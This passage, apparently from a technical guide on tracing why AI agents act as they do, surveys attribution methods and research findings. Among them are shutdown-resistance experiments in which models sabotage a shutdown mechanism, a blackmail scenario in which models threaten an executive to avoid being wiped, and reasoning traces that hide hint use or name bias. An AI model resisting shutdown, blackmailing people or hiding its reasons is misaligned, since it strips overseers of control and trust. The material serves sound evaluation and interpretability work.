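A single action can have several sources. The order number in the payment request may come from the ticket, and the amount from the old policy. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator ask about one part of an action, such as where a value came from or which policy the action was based on. The paper collects 1,396 such questions about recorded runs, along with the correct sources, which GPT-5.6 proposed and people checked.

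Their method doesn't need access to the agent's model. Small open models read the trace and compare the actual action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as a payment without that amount. The software calculates how sensitive this comparison is to each earlier word and gives extra weight to words related to the question. Three small models rank the possible sources, and another language model chooses when they disagree.

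This system found the labeled source for 64.5% of the test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the trace directly, found it for 60.4%. ContextCite, which could not use the question, scored 37% to 42% on the same small models.

These percentages don't measure causal accuracy, because the labels mark where information visibly entered the run, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from the causes inside the acting model. A small model may also respond to different words than the ones that influenced the agent. The method is better suited to choosing which passages to test than to proving that one of them caused the action.

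### The lines in Grok's prompt

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted extremist and offensive messages on the social network X. xAI attributed them to an update that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI then removed parts of the instructions and ran other experiments to see which lines were responsible. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it named three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating the post. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hateful views already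 present in a conversation.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but the statement gives no rates of offensive replies with and without each line. We therefore can't tell whether one line was enough, whether all three were needed, or how much removing some other line would have helped. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* also mentions separate instructions added a day earlier, which could have contributed.

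The statement, as copied in *Groks instructies*, describes the cause as independent of the underlying language model. This may explain why Grok's behavior changed when the update went live, but it doesn't show that another model would have written the same posts from the same instructions. Grok's training may have made those instructions more dangerous. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out, xAI has disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

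### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested whether unclear instructions could explain this. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems, which it had to request one at a time. The third problem came with a warning that requesting the next one would shut the machine down before the model had submitted its answers.

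The researchers changed the instructions or the timing of the shutdown and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step they expected:

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
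| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task | 100% |

The 93% in the first row includes runs in which Gemini tried to submit its answers early or looked at a file, so it isn't the rate at which Gemini sabotaged the shutdown. The clearer instructions also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

The last row is an especially useful control because it removes the conflict without adding an instruction to put shutdown first. Together, the results support the view that the unfinished task caused most of the resistance. However, the third version does more than give shutdown priority. It also tells the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes stopped without making a request, treating this as the way to comply. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that added instruction.

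Even with perfect compliance in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that Gemini has a mild preference for self-preservation, and it doesn't expect its instructions to work in every environment. In 89% of the second-version runs where Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

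A critic in the comments under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* read the results differently, suggesting that the model may recognize that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. A clear instruction would then stop the model from avoiding shutdown without removing its reasoning for doing so. The researchers replied that they made their edits to find which factors strongly affected the outcome in this environment, which they considered a poor place to look for an independent wish to survive.

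Clearer wording was less effective in Palisade's own experiments. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) found that it reduced but did not eliminate resistance, even when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade's wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tried it in its own setup. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covering more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the developer's instructions than in the user's message. A result from one wording therefore doesn't show how a model responds to shutdown in general.

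### A length limit and a missing history

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a search for the causes of a decline in its coding agent, Claude Code. One cause was a new instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing before release had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions and compared results on a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop with the new instruction for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

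The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a wider set of tests is more likely to produce a false positive. Anthropic also attributes the drop to the new line "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line might have been harmless on its own.

Another cause was a bug that deleted too much of an agent's reasoning from its history. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning only once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent could still see its past actions but gradually lost the reasons for them, and users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

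Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning a few weeks earlier. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Two unrelated experiments also made the history bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic identified and reversed all three changes but did not estimate how much of the decline each caused.

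## Finding the decisive sentence in written reasoning

Claude Code's work got worse when a bug deleted its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning had been guiding its actions. In the refund run, the reasoning in step 4 has so far been a single sentence, "a full refund is due", but real models often write far more before they act. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to math problems in *Thought Anchors*, with an average of 144 sentences each. They analyzed the solutions by sentence because a single token rarely expresses a complete thought, while a paragraph may contain several.

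### Forcing an answer after each sentence

The simplest test is to stop the model after a sentence and make it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is". If pᵢ is the distribution of answers after sentence i, then

forced-answer importance = D(pᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

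D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

This test undervalues sentences that begin a long calculation. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which led it to 19 by sentence 41. If the model is forced to answer right after sentence 13, the test assigns that sentence no importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

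### Letting the model finish

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue to the end. Some continuations keep the original sentence Sᵢ and end in answers Aᵢ. Others start just before it, so the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ, and these end in answers A′ᵢ. The comparison is

resampling importance = D[p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

For "a full refund is due", the invented figures might look like this:

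| Outcome | Sentence resampled | Sentence kept | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| 40 euros | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Passed to a human | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The second row, for example, is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.01) = 1.24. The total is 1.03, and most of it comes from an outcome that occurs only once in 100 continuations when the agent keeps the sentence. With two such continuations and 97 overpayments, the divergence would have been 0.79, so rare outcomes make the measure unstable even with 100 continuations.

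As with actions, resampling also dilutes the effect, because the new sentence often means the same as the old one. In the refund run, this happens about six times in ten. Bogdan and colleagues leave those continuations out:

counterfactual importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

where Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Among the remaining four in ten, the chances of the three outcomes are about 0.02, 0.87 and 0.11, and the divergence rises from 1.03 to 4.07.

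To compare meanings, a small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar the lists are. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the dataset's median, about 0.8. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because about half of all pairs will count as different however similar they are. The estimate also becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter.

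### Plans and second thoughts

The 20 solutions came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong solution to each. They ran 100 continuations per sentence, which comes to about 14,400 for a solution of average length.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had more counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. The forced-answer method had ranked calculations highest. The two results are compatible because once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, for example, the arithmetic usually follows, so the decision scores higher than the arithmetic under resampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

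Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for measures of importance that take less compute than resampling. They measured how much attention each sentence received from later ones, and separately blocked that attention to see how the later text changed. Both measures correlated only weakly with resampling, averaging 0.22 and 0.20. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention measure on a 7-billion-parameter model and again found many planning and self-reflective sentences among the most influential. Given the weak correlation, I wouldn't treat this as a replication of the resampling result.

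### Deleted thoughts that return

Suppose the agent replaces "a full refund is due" with something else, but two sentences later writes "so the customer gets the whole 200 euros back". If this happens in 80% of continuations, and the chance of overpayment is 0.98 with the thought and 0.02 without it, the average after the deletion is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.79

Deleting the sentence seems to lower the chance of overpayment by only 0.19, although removing the thought altogether would lower it by 0.96. A model's components can similarly compensate for one another. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single reasoning steps gave negative results, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

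Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent a thought is:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from there.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the score, delete that sentence too, and continue from its position.
4. Stop when the thought no longer returns, or at a fixed limit.

The score is the thought's resilience. To measure its effect, they keep only continuations in which the thought never reappears:

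counterfactual++ importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

This stricter condition can introduce its own bias, because the continuations in which a thought does not return may be unusual in other ways. In some of them, the refund agent might notice the date on the old policy, which both keeps the thought of a full refund from returning and leads to the right payment. The measure would then attribute to the deleted sentence an effect that came partly from noticing the date. An evaluator should read some of the remaining continuations to see what replaced the thought.

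### What mattered in the blackmail runs

Macar and colleagues tested their method on a scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and ran 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

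Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Many readers would nonetheless pick out a sentence like "My primary goal is survival" as the decisive one. Planning sentences, such as a decision to threaten the executive by email, had more effect than those about self-preservation. The older measure, which did not account for returning thoughts, gave all types roughly equal importance.

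This is good evidence that those sentences did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the models' motives, because the emails about the wipe were still in the context, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could have acted through the plans without being stated. Macar and colleagues also don't consider their result definitive on whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

They also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs barely changed the blackmail rate. Sampling from the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. This advantage may not hold everywhere, since in math problems 32% of the model's own sentences had no immediate effect on its reasoning, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. An evaluator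 of the refund agent could try both methods, typing in "this policy may be outdated" and also sampling until the agent writes something similar itself.

### Measuring direction

A divergence shows that a sentence changed the outcomes but not whether it made the actual outcome more likely. It can also be large because probability moved between two outcomes that nobody is asking about. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

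A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the chance of reaching the run's actual final answer from the text so far, and Q is the same chance after the model adds step a. In the refund run, the advantage of "a full refund is due" is Q − V = 0.98 − 0.60 = +0.38. Shen and colleagues' method, which measures the chance of success instead, gives a loss of the same size at step 4.

In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost alike. The model first wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and later whether its error was in the coordinates of point A. The first step changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

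Du and colleagues found that such steps were rare. They generated ten solutions to each of 180 math problems with small Qwen3 models and ran 50 continuations from each step, treating each paragraph as a step. For the smallest model, with its long thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Reading the reasoning is a poor way to find decisive sentences. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what the noise in the data would have allowed. Judges trained on labeled examples did better on wrong answers, where 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were influential, compared with 8% to 16% on right answers. This is fairly good news for people investigating failures, but the trained judges may have had an easy cue, because wrong answers often first appear in the final sentence.

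Advantage can also miss a step that the answer depends on, because a calculation that the model would do correctly on every attempt scores zero. It is therefore suited to finding what changed the odds in this run, and counterfactual++ importance to finding which thoughts the outcome needed.

### Whether the reasoning is sincere

All these tests assume that the written reasoning is worth studying, but the model may reach its answer by a computation that the text doesn't describe. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model given the hint "the answer is 4" worked backwards and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce 4. Models also make errors in their written reasoning and silently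 correct them before answering.

The text can also lag behind the model's internal states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer long before another model could tell it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the text lagged much less for DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat less for GPT-OSS. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected large changes, which fits the finding in *Thought Anchors* that uncertainty is important.

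Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal state already favored the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because anyone solving a problem can favor an answer before writing it down. However, 58% of the mismatches they detected came after the internal signal had settled, and replacing the text at such steps hardly changed accuracy.

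Resampling avoids much of this problem because it measures how a sentence affects the outcome, whether or not the sentence reports the model's real reasons. It should also show that text written after the answer has settled has little effect.

Macar and colleagues found that written reasoning can carry an influence it never mentions. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name, comparing stereotypically Black female names with White male ones. The reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. But the names changed which sentences appeared, and in a statistical model, those changes accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. The study also shows that a sentence can correlate strongly with a decision while barely affecting it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time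 but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

The reply fails when something affects the answer without passing through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer from a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer. Suppose the leftover promise of full refunds in the instructions makes the agent pay 200 euros whatever it writes. Every sentence of its reasoning will then correctly show an effect near zero, but this won't identify the promise as the cause.

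In other cases, the prompt slightly influences many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Searching this reasoning for one decisive sentence would miss the hint, which was the decisive text.

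When no sentence in the reasoning is influential, the decisive factor may be in the model's input. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model for moral judgments, and 58% of its responses contained at least one influential step. That fell to 15% when the prompt included a suggested verdict. An evaluator who finds no influential sentence should therefore try editing the input.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

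Published sentence-level tests use open models, because resampling needs the original reasoning and a way to continue from the middle of it. Users outside Anthropic have neither for the strongest Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the visible text is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. Current Claude models also reject requests in which the user has written the beginning of the reply. OpenAI provides the full reasoning for its open gpt-oss models but not for the models it hosts, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

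Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. Editing a summary has no effect on a Claude model, because the model never receives it. Summaries can also be empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's summaries for 22 human rights cases were empty 50%, 20% and 7% of the time under three different prompts, although the model had used thousands of reasoning tokens.

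An evaluator can still treat all the reasoning between two actions as one step and resample it as a whole. If summaries are available, the evaluator can check whether continuations whose summaries mention the policy's date end better, but this would show only a correlation.

Editing earlier documents has become harder as well. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error if a user changes earlier messages but sends back the reasoning that followed them. Anthropic introduced this check to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. The evaluator can drop the affected reasoning, but then has to drop it from the placebo replays too. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the new policy with that of the lost reasoning.

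For future runs, the shop could make the agent record the amount due and the relevant policy clause in a tool call before it pays. An evaluator could then test that recorded conclusion, though the extra step may change how the agent behaves. The shop could also run the task on an open model and resample its sentences, which can suggest what to look for but can't show what caused the original payment.

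The provider could also run the sentence-level tests itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers for more general evidence, including whether their models need written reasoning for complex tasks and whether monitoring that reasoning reveals more than monitoring actions alone. Such disclosures would help an evaluator judge how far to trust a model's reasoning in general, but somebody with access would still have to resample a particular run to find the sentence that led to its refund.

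## Causal tracing inside the model

If the shop runs its refund agent on an open model, an evaluator can also search the computation that produced the sentence "a full refund is due". A language model processes its context in a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 480 hidden states that an evaluator could change.

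Activation patching copies a state from one pass of the model into another to see whether the output changes. The probes that Zheng and colleagues trained only read activations, so they do not test whether a state affects the output.

### Three passes

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the best-known form of activation patching. They wanted to find where a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. The method takes three passes:

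1. In the clean pass, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The software saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted pass, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the last pass, the software adds the same noise but restores one state, at one position and layer, to its saved clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual.

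If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each pass, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

A state with a large indirect effect carries much of the information that the noise destroyed. Repeating the third pass for every position and layer gives a map of these effects. Each pass gives the probability of the next token directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it from many continuations. But the noise is random, so Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each prompt.

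They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. States just before the answer had large effects, as expected, but so did states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, long before the model had to answer. Restoring the state there at about layer 15 raised the average probability to 15.0%, recovering about 35% of the loss. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised it to 19.5%, or 60% of the loss, although picking the best result afterwards inflates this figure somewhat. The paper's main text gives a larger effect for layer 15, 8.7 points instead of the 6.5 that these averages imply, but the location is the same.

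Meng and colleagues tested MLPs and attention separately by restoring the outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time, since restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

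Some outputs don't follow the average pattern. When the model named the company behind "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" mattered most, not the last word of the name. An evaluator who has to explain a single output therefore needs a trace of that output.

### Tracing the word "full"

Suppose the shop's old and current policies differ only in the refund for damaged goods, which is 100 percent in the old policy and 20 percent in the current one. The evaluator wants to know where inside the model the old figure influenced the word "full" in "a full refund is due".

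The clean pass is the one whose behavior needs explaining, so here it contains the old policy, even though that policy led to the mistake. Instead of adding noise, the evaluator puts the current policy in the corrupted pass. They then choose one state, at layer 20 on the policy's percentage, and copy it in both directions. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Pass | Chance of "full" | Log-odds |
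|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Current policy | 0.03 | −3.48 |
| Current policy, with the state from the old-policy pass | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| Old policy, with the state from the current-policy pass | 0.21 | −1.32 |

The total effect is 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. Copying the state into the current-policy pass raises the chance of "full" by 0.12, or 21% of the total effect. Removing it from the old-policy pass lowers the chance by 0.39, or 68% of the total effect. In log-odds, the same quantity as the logit in ContextCite, each change is about 1.7 out of a total effect of 3.9, or 45%.

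All three percentages describe the same state. They differ because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so the effect is smaller at 0.03 than at 0.60. Measuring in log-odds removes this distortion, but the evaluator may still want to report probabilities, because the shop's losses depend on how often the agent overpays.

### Choices that change the result

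Noise and a swapped prompt test different things, because noise removes nearly all the model's information about the affected words, while swapping 100 for 20 changes only the percentage. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the normal spread of the numbers representing tokens, because noise equal to the normal spread had too little effect to trace.

According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the swapped prompt essentially defines the task under study. The paper traces multiple-choice answers by swapping either the right option's symbol or its content. In the refund case, swapping the percentage shows how the amount reached the conclusion. Swapping the policy's date would show whether the agent considered the policy's age, and could lead to entirely different states.

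The choice between restoring and removing a state matters even more when two states contribute to the mistake. If the model writes "full" only when both are present, removing one prevents the mistake, but restoring just one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the mistake back, but the mistake still happens when only one is removed. The old policy and the leftover promise of full refunds could each be enough on their own.

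The output measure also has to fit the question. The probability of "full" can fall because the model shifts toward "partial" or toward passing the case to a human. Comparing only "full" with "partial" would miss the second shift. Other measures cover all possible next tokens. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used one because its model passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, too few for a test based on right answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used two measures. One tracked how close the whole distribution came to that of the clean pass, and the other tracked how far the right answer moved up the ranking.

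Patching a single state shows that it matters but not how its effect reaches the output. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another and leaves their other connections alone. In a related test, Meng and colleagues restored an early state but fixed the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. The earliest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that the effect depended on those MLPs. Fixing the attention components instead produced no such change.

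Patching everything exactly takes a long time. In the sequential patching study, a single token position took about 30 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, a context of 10,000 tokens would take more than three days. Evaluators can estimate the effects from gradients instead, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation:

estimated effect = gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

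Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, can estimate the effect of every component or connection at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. In the refund example, the slope at a probability of 0.03 is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029 per unit of log-odds. Multiplying by the change of 1.74 gives an estimated effect of 0.05, whereas exact patching gave 0.12. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, which is to use gradients to find promising candidates and exact patching to confirm them.

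Liu and colleagues save computation in the same way when they trace an agent's actions back to passages in its history. Each of their small models needs two ordinary passes and one backward pass, while ContextCite needs 64 ordinary passes.

### The best place to make a change

Meng and colleagues also used their traces to choose where to edit the model. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as saying that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method works well, which seemed to support the idea that the edited layer stored the fact.

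Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to change each fact at several layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = [P(after) − P(before)] / [1 − P(before)]

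At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The results for other methods and tasks are stronger evidence. Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on five tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Two of the methods were versions of fine-tuning that limited how much any weight could change. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

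Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the traces were wrong. Each layer adds to the same running state, so an edit at one layer may override information that the model normally picks up at another. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited layer caused the original mistake. Tracing shows where the information was in the original computation, which is what an evaluator needs to explain a past refund. A developer who wants to prevent the next one needs to know where a change can alter the answer, and editing shows that.

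Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found a similar gap in agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one even though there is only one. In each of five model families, they found a direction in the hidden state that controlled whether the agent asked or acted. Moving the state along this direction at the last token of the prompt turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into the right action. Moving it along random directions changed at most one case in any family.

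Zavattari and colleagues then retrained only the layers around that point. This worked reliably in one of the five families. In three others, ordinary training on corrected examples worked better, and in the fifth the result varied between attempts. They had written down a rule in advance to predict where local retraining would succeed, but both it and a revised version failed. Only these five of the thirteen candidate families suited the experiment, so the results may not apply to most models.

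### When other components take over

Removing a component can make it look less important than it was. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "full", and a later layer adds 1.4 more than before when the component is removed. The log-odds then fall by only 0.6. That figure correctly measures the effect of removing the component, but it understates what the component contributed to the original output.

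The evaluator can measure that contribution by holding the later layers at their original values while removing the component. The log-odds then fall by the full 2.0, although the model would never behave this way on its own. Much the same problem arises when an evaluator deletes a thought from written reasoning and it returns, and Macar and colleagues also solved it by preventing the return.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that redundant pathways are one reason it is hard to find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. They recommend testing necessity by disabling the set and checking whether the behavior disappears, and sufficiency by disabling everything else and checking whether the behavior remains. The evaluator should compare both results with those for random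 sets of the same size, since disabling a large part of a model usually damages its behavior.

### A route the model doesn't normally use

A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, and an evaluator may want to replace only the part that represents, for example, the refund percentage. Researchers usually look for a direction in the state and swap the state's position along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) showed that such a swap can change the output through a route that was inactive in both original passes.

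An example with a two-number state shows how. The first number is 1 with the old policy and 0 with the current one, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is 0 with either policy. The state is therefore (1, 0) with the old policy and (0, 0) with the current one, and this part of the model plays no role in the refund.

Now the evaluator swaps the position along the diagonal, which mixes the two numbers equally. The old-policy state lies halfway along the diagonal towards (1, 1), so the patched state becomes (0.5, 0.5). The later layers respond to the second number, which has changed from 0 to 0.5, so the output changes even though neither policy ever affects the output through this state.

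In this example, replacing the whole state exposes the problem, because the patched state is then (1, 0) and the output stays the same. An evaluator should be suspicious whenever swapping part of a state has more effect than swapping all of it. But this isn't proof of an error, because the rest of the state might contain something that counteracts the part. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) also replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations.

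### Drawing the whole pathway

Patching finds places that matter, but an evaluator may want to follow the influence all the way from the policy to the word "full". Anthropic introduced a method for this in March 2025, called attribution graphs. It works roughly like this:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using a large number of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of refunds.
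2. Replace the MLPs with these features for one prompt. Add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its states. The direct influence of one feature on another then becomes linear.
4. Calculate the strength of every link.
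5. Remove weak links, group similar features and label the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model to check that the output responds as the graph predicts.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) writes the strength of a link from a source s to a target t as

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a is how active the source is, and w is how strongly it affects the target on this prompt. If a feature for "100 percent" has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature for "full refund", it contributes 1.2 to the second feature.

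In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. But Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, so the published examples are not typical.

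Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show how the percentage in the old policy led to "full refund", but not why the model attended to that percentage rather than to the policy's date, which an investigator may need to know. The correction terms also leave a gap, because they make the output match without explaining the part of the computation that the features missed.

The graphs have since become easier to produce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a graph of only the 7,500 most influential features takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes groups of components and includes results for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* builds a small graph for each sentence of written reasoning, so that researchers can compare what the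 model wrote with what it computed.

Researchers still can't easily tell how much of a computation a graph captures. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues estimated that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior. They also complained that researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures and simple baselines, and that different methods use measures that can't be compared. They proposed testing whether a result holds with a new random seed or a reworded prompt. For the refund, the evaluator could reword the ticket and check whether the same path still leads from the policy to the conclusion.

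### Agents with long histories

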